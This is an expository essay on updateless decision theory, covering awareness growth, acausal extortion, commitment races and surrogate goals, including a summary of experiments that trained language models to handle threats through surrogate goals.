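An agent that commits early may misjudge how likely some kind of extorter is, or may never have thought of that kind. Coming to conceive of a possibility that one's prior left out is called awareness growth. It is a particular problem for updateless agents, because they are committed to the plan that was best for a world without that possibility.

Macé and colleagues examine this in a version of their game of Chicken where the driver has never conceived of a resolute predictor. She is certain that if her policy is never to swerve, the predictor will foresee this and swerve. Then she sees the predictor driving on. Her prior did not allow for this, and it now occurs to her that some predictors might be resolute.

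A closed-mindedly updateless agent ignores the new thought and keeps to its plan, so the driver crashes. But an agent cannot always keep to its plan, because the plan may not cover a situation that the agent had been unable to imagine.

An open-mindedly updateless agent replaces its prior with the probabilities it should have assigned at the outset if it had been able to think of everything it can think of now. It then follows the policy that would have been best by those probabilities. The driver therefore asks how likely a resolute predictor should have seemed before the game began. Unlike an ordinary updater, she does not treat the fact that the predictor is driving at her as evidence that it is resolute. By the earlier calculation, she should swerve if the probability is more than one in ten and drive on if it is less.

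Suppose her answer is 20%. A responsive predictor can foresee that the driver will drive on if it swerves, because she will never think of resolute predictors, and that she will swerve if it drives on, because that will make her think of them. It therefore drives on, and she loses 1 to an opponent that would have given way to a closed-minded driver.

Macé and colleagues define two kinds of open-minded agent in response. One always follows the policy that is best by its revised prior, which they call ex-ante optimal. The other, which they call unexploitable, does the same unless changing its plan would let an opponent profit from having made it aware of something. In that case, it keeps to a plan that it found acceptable before. The driver's results are as follows:

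| Kind of driver | Against a responsive predictor | Against a resolute predictor | Average if 20% are resolute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-minded | 0 | −10 | −2 |
| Open-minded, unexploitable | 0 | −10 | −2 |
| Open-minded, ex-ante optimal | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Her policy can't be both ex-ante optimal and unexploitable here. Only never swerving is safe from exploitation, and by her revised prior it loses twice as much on average as swerving. Macé and colleagues prefer the ex-ante optimal kind. They argue that an agent that endorses its revised prior and doesn't want to follow a policy that is worse by that prior must accept that others will sometimes exploit it. They think the unexploitable kind puts too much weight on avoiding exploitation.

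An open-minded agent might still want to make itself closed-minded. It could find that open-mindedness takes too much computation, or expect open-mindedness to lead it to beliefs it now rejects. Others might also respond better to a closed-minded agent because they can simulate it more easily, which would make its commitments more effective. An agent that becomes closed-minded for this last reason is back in a commitment race.

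Someone who reads Roko's argument for the first time also undergoes awareness growth. An acausal extorter cannot cause this the way the predictor does, because the target never sees it do anything. The target has to think of the extorter unaided or hear about it from someone like Roko. An open-minded target then asks how much weight it should have given such an extorter from the start, which may be very little.

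How to choose the revised prior is still disputed. One popular rule keeps the ratios between the old probabilities unchanged. It does not specify how much probability to give the new possibility, and its critics argue that becoming aware of that possibility can be evidence about the relative probabilities of the old ones.

### Lizard World

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) gives a more general reason for letting agents revise their priors. In one example, the predictor from counterfactual mugging comes back every week to ask for another $100, always because of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed the other way, the predictor would have paid the agent $10,000 for every week in which it predicted the agent would pay. If the first payment was worthwhile according to the prior, so are all the rest, and a UDT agent pays forever. By the hundredth week, even people who were happy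 to pay at first may feel that they are wasting money on a world that never existed. The feeling may be stronger if the predictor uses a digit of pi instead of a coin, since the digit could not have been different.

The inventor of a thought experiment gives the agent the right prior, but a real agent has to learn what problem it is facing, so it needs a broad prior that gives some weight to many strange worlds. Demski imagines an agent whose prior gave it a 50% chance of ending up in Lizard World instead of on Earth. The lizards value updating for its own sake, and they richly reward anyone whose policy is to act as an updating agent would. A UDT agent with this prior refuses to pay the mugger on Earth, even after learning that it is on Earth, because the lizards would have rewarded a policy of refusing. A UDT agent with a broad prior may therefore never really learn, and may follow the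 arbitrary wishes of creatures that do not exist.

A strict acausal extorter demands compliance even after an all-clear. It is much like the lizards, except that it uses punishments instead of rewards. In the running example, a UDT agent keeps complying no matter what it learns if its prior gave such an extorter more than a 10% chance.

Demski considers a requirement called Eventual Learning, under which the agent is updateless about recent evidence but eventually updates on every fact. It can keep paying a mugger who tosses a new coin each week, but it eventually stops paying one who keeps citing the same toss. A target that met this requirement would comply for a while after learning that there was no extorter, and then stop. Demski offers the requirement mainly to show what UDT lacks, and doesn't firmly endorse it.

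In an imaginary conversation, a critic objects that a UDT agent gives up what looks best in its own branch only when it has a good reason, so a rule that makes it forget other branches would make it ignore good reasons. Demski answers that a reason that comes from the prior is only as good as the prior. Suppose engineers knew exactly what people value and wanted to build a UDT agent to pursue it. The critic would give the agent humanity's own prior, but nobody knows exactly what that is. If there were two candidates, and a compromise between them would be catastrophic by the standards of the correct one, the engineers would want the agent to find out which was correct and revise its prior. Demski argues that people are just as uncertain about their own priors, so they should revise them as they learn which prior they ought to have had.

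This is a good argument for releasing an agent from a prior it adopted naively, but the agent still has to tell whether it has learned that its prior was wrong or only which branch it is in. Suppose an agent gave an extorter a 20% chance of existing, then learned that there was none. It could conclude that the risk was real even though no extorter existed, in which case it stays bound by its commitment, or that the extorter never deserved 20%, in which case it is free.

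Demski also sketches a way to limit the influence of such branches by treating the prior as the result of bargaining among hypotheses. A hypothesis that required large sacrifices in other branches would count as greedy and get little weight. An extorter's branch would presumably be among the greediest, but nobody has worked out the details.

### Learning and bargaining power

Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on updatelessness, doubts that open-mindedness removes the trade-off between learning and bargaining power. A driver in Chicken who waits to see what the other driver does never crashes, but she encourages the other driver to keep going. If she commits to ignoring what the other driver does, she keeps her bargaining power but risks a crash. Even predicting the other driver's move is a way of learning about it, so she may have a reason to commit before she has thought the matter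 through. She can't avoid the trade-off by learning everything first and then deciding which facts to use, because that decision would depend on what she had learned.

Yudkowsky replied that an updateless agent never needs to remain ignorant, because it responds to new information as its past self would have wanted.

Soto agreed that an updateless agent can safely learn things. In Soto's view, the difficulty is that the agent has to decide from its prior how far its actions should depend on what it learns. Greater dependence lets the agent respond better to what it finds, but gives others more ways to manipulate it. No rule strikes the right balance for every prior, so agents with different priors may adopt policies that clash.

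The best policy against extortion depends heavily on the prior. A target that always learns whether an extorter is resolute before it has to respond could still refuse everyone, losing 10 to each resolute extorter and nothing to the responsive ones. It could instead pay only the resolute extorters, losing 1 to each, but this gives responsive extorters a reason to become resolute. If 5% of extorters are resolute to begin with, refusing everyone loses 0.5 on average, and paying the resolute ones is better as long as fewer than about 47% of the responsive extorters become resolute. If only 1% are resolute to begin with, refusing everyone loses 0.1 on average, and paying the resolute ones is better only if fewer than about 9% of the responsive extorters become resolute. The target has to estimate both percentages before it meets any extorters.

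If an agent's estimates are right, the information can only help it, as Yudkowsky says, because the agent can always choose to refuse everyone. Soto is concerned about agents whose estimates are wrong or differ from those of the agents they meet.

Greater intelligence may not prevent commitment races. Soto points out that a stronger Go player finds it easier to beat a human but no easier to beat a copy of itself. Similarly, as agents get better at finding agreements, they also get better at finding ways to take a little more than their share. Soto thinks it less likely than not that most superintelligences could easily coordinate without falling into commitment races. Competition might eliminate agents that stake everything on an early prior, much as gamblers who bet too much of their money eventually go broke. But it might also eliminate agents that keep giving way, since others would take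 most of their resources.

### Updating on calculations alone

One of Soto's readers proposed a compromise in which an agent stays updateless about what it observes but updates on what it calculates. The agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly, which should limit commitment races, and it could still cooperate in the kinds of Newcomb-like problems that are common in the real world. It would do badly in counterfactual muggings that used a digit of pi, because it would refuse to pay once it had calculated the digit. The reader thought such cases would be rare enough to accept the loss.

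The alternative is to be updateless about calculations too, which researchers call logical updatelessness. In a comment on *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, Wei Dai writes that even if an agent proves that its opponent won't swerve, it perhaps shouldn't treat this as fixed when making its own decision. Dai lists logical updatelessness among the unsolved problems in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, because it is unclear how to make the idea work. An agent can decide in advance what to do if it sees a red or green light, but planning for mathematical discoveries is much harder because its later self will understand things that it doesn't understand yet.

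The compromise avoids this difficulty, and Demski leaned toward it in 2019, though he was uncomfortable treating the two kinds of uncertainty so differently. Soto has two objections to the compromise. The first is that there is no sharp line between calculation and observation, a point associated with the philosopher W. V. Quine. Another reader replied that unlimited computing power would settle any mathematical question, but an agent would still have to observe the world to learn which of several possible worlds it was in.

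Soto's second objection, which is harder to answer, is that other agents may see an advantage in exploiting those that update on their calculations. If an agent gives way to anyone it can prove to be stubborn, others gain by being stubborn. The agent could commit to not giving way, but it would have to do this before making the calculation, when it might not know enough to choose its commitments well.

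The compromise leaves the agent exposed to acausal extortion. A threat it receives is an observation, so it can refuse, as defenders of UDT recommend. But it learns about an acausal extorter only by reasoning. If it works out that the extorter is resolute, it treats this as fixed and gives in, like the superintelligence that settles for $1 in cousin_it's game. It still has some protection, because it can also use any reasoning that shows such an extorter is unlikely.

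### Surrogate goals

Agents that can't be sure of avoiding bad commitments may still be able to make the results less harmful. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing catastrophic conflict between AI systems, published an agenda on this in April 2026. It gives the example of two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before either learns of the other's. They could each promise to back down if the demands proved incompatible, but then each would have a reason to exploit the other's promise by demanding more. The Center also counts a resolution to follow UDT from now on as a commitment.

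The agenda is about safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that make all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. For example, an agent can adopt a surrogate goal, a new goal that draws threats away from what it really cares about. The Center's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished 2016 work by Caspar Oesterheld and credits Yudkowsky with a similar one.

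Baumann (2017), in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, illustrates surrogate goals with someone who is afraid of death threats. She gives herself a new and pointless goal of preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. If she cares about this strongly enough, and an extorter knows it, the extorter can threaten to make the sphere instead of killing her. She may still pay, but if she refuses and the extorter carries out the threat, the only result is a harmless metal sphere.

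The extorter also needs a reason to accept the substitute. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, consider a rival who threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking a business. The owner's AI agent treats the rival burning $100 as equally bad, so the rival can threaten that instead, at the same expense and with the same chance of success. The rival then has no reason to prefer either threat, so the Center suggests making the agent care slightly more about the surrogate goal.

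In the running example, if 5% of extorters are resolute, the target should refuse to pay, and it loses 0.5 on average to the resolute ones. With a surrogate goal, the real loss falls to zero, as long as those extorters threaten the surrogate instead. If 20% are resolute, the target should pay, and it still loses 1 each time. Refusing would now be harmless in itself, but an extorter who foresaw it would go back to threatening what the target really cares about. The target therefore has to keep paying to prevent something that wouldn't hurt it. To do this, a CDT agent would need to change its goals or bind itself. Baumann points out that a UDT agent can follow the policy of taking such threats seriously, if that is the best policy for its original goals.

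Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether they could get language models to behave this way. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money, and checked whether the models responded alike to both. Telling a model to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly. Training a model on examples worked much better, as did a procedure with three separate prompts. In that procedure, the model first checks for a threat to burn money, then translates it into the ordinary threat, and finally responds to the translation without seeing the original. This procedure also had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 situations where money might burn for some other reason, it changed the models' behavior by about 1% to 5%, compared with about 9% for the trained models. The experiments used older models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and the only possible responses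 to a threat were to give in or not. Deciding what counts as the same response would be harder if the target could also fight back.

Another kind of safe Pareto improvement takes effect after bargaining fails. In an example from the Center, agents A and B are negotiating over the values of a successor. A demands a 50% share, while B demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. They could keep the same demands but agree that, if these clash, they will fight without the device. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni et al., 2024) describes programs that do this. Each program follows its default strategy unless the other is willing to switch to the same improved outcome. Under certain assumptions, each agent prefers to take part, and none ends up worse off than if it had conceded everything. These assumptions are demanding. For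 instance, the agents must commit independently and be able to verify how the other's program would have responded to different commitments.

An agent can also adopt such methods too late. The Center warns that hasty commitments might rule them out, and that surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments. An agent that expects threats against a goal it doesn't yet care about has less reason to moderate its demands than one that already has the surrogate goal and wants to avoid those threats. Baumann suggests adopting a surrogate goal before committing never to give in. Some extorters might punish that commitment to discourage it, and the punishment would then fall on the surrogate goal.

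A surrogate goal can deflect an unsent threat only if the extorter learns from its model of the target that the goal exists and that the target would give in to protect it. This might be possible if the target is an AI system whose code the extorter can read. If the model dates from before the target adopted the goal, the extorter will still threaten what the target originally cared about. Most human targets could not use this defense, because people can't easily make themselves care about arbitrary objects such as platinum spheres.
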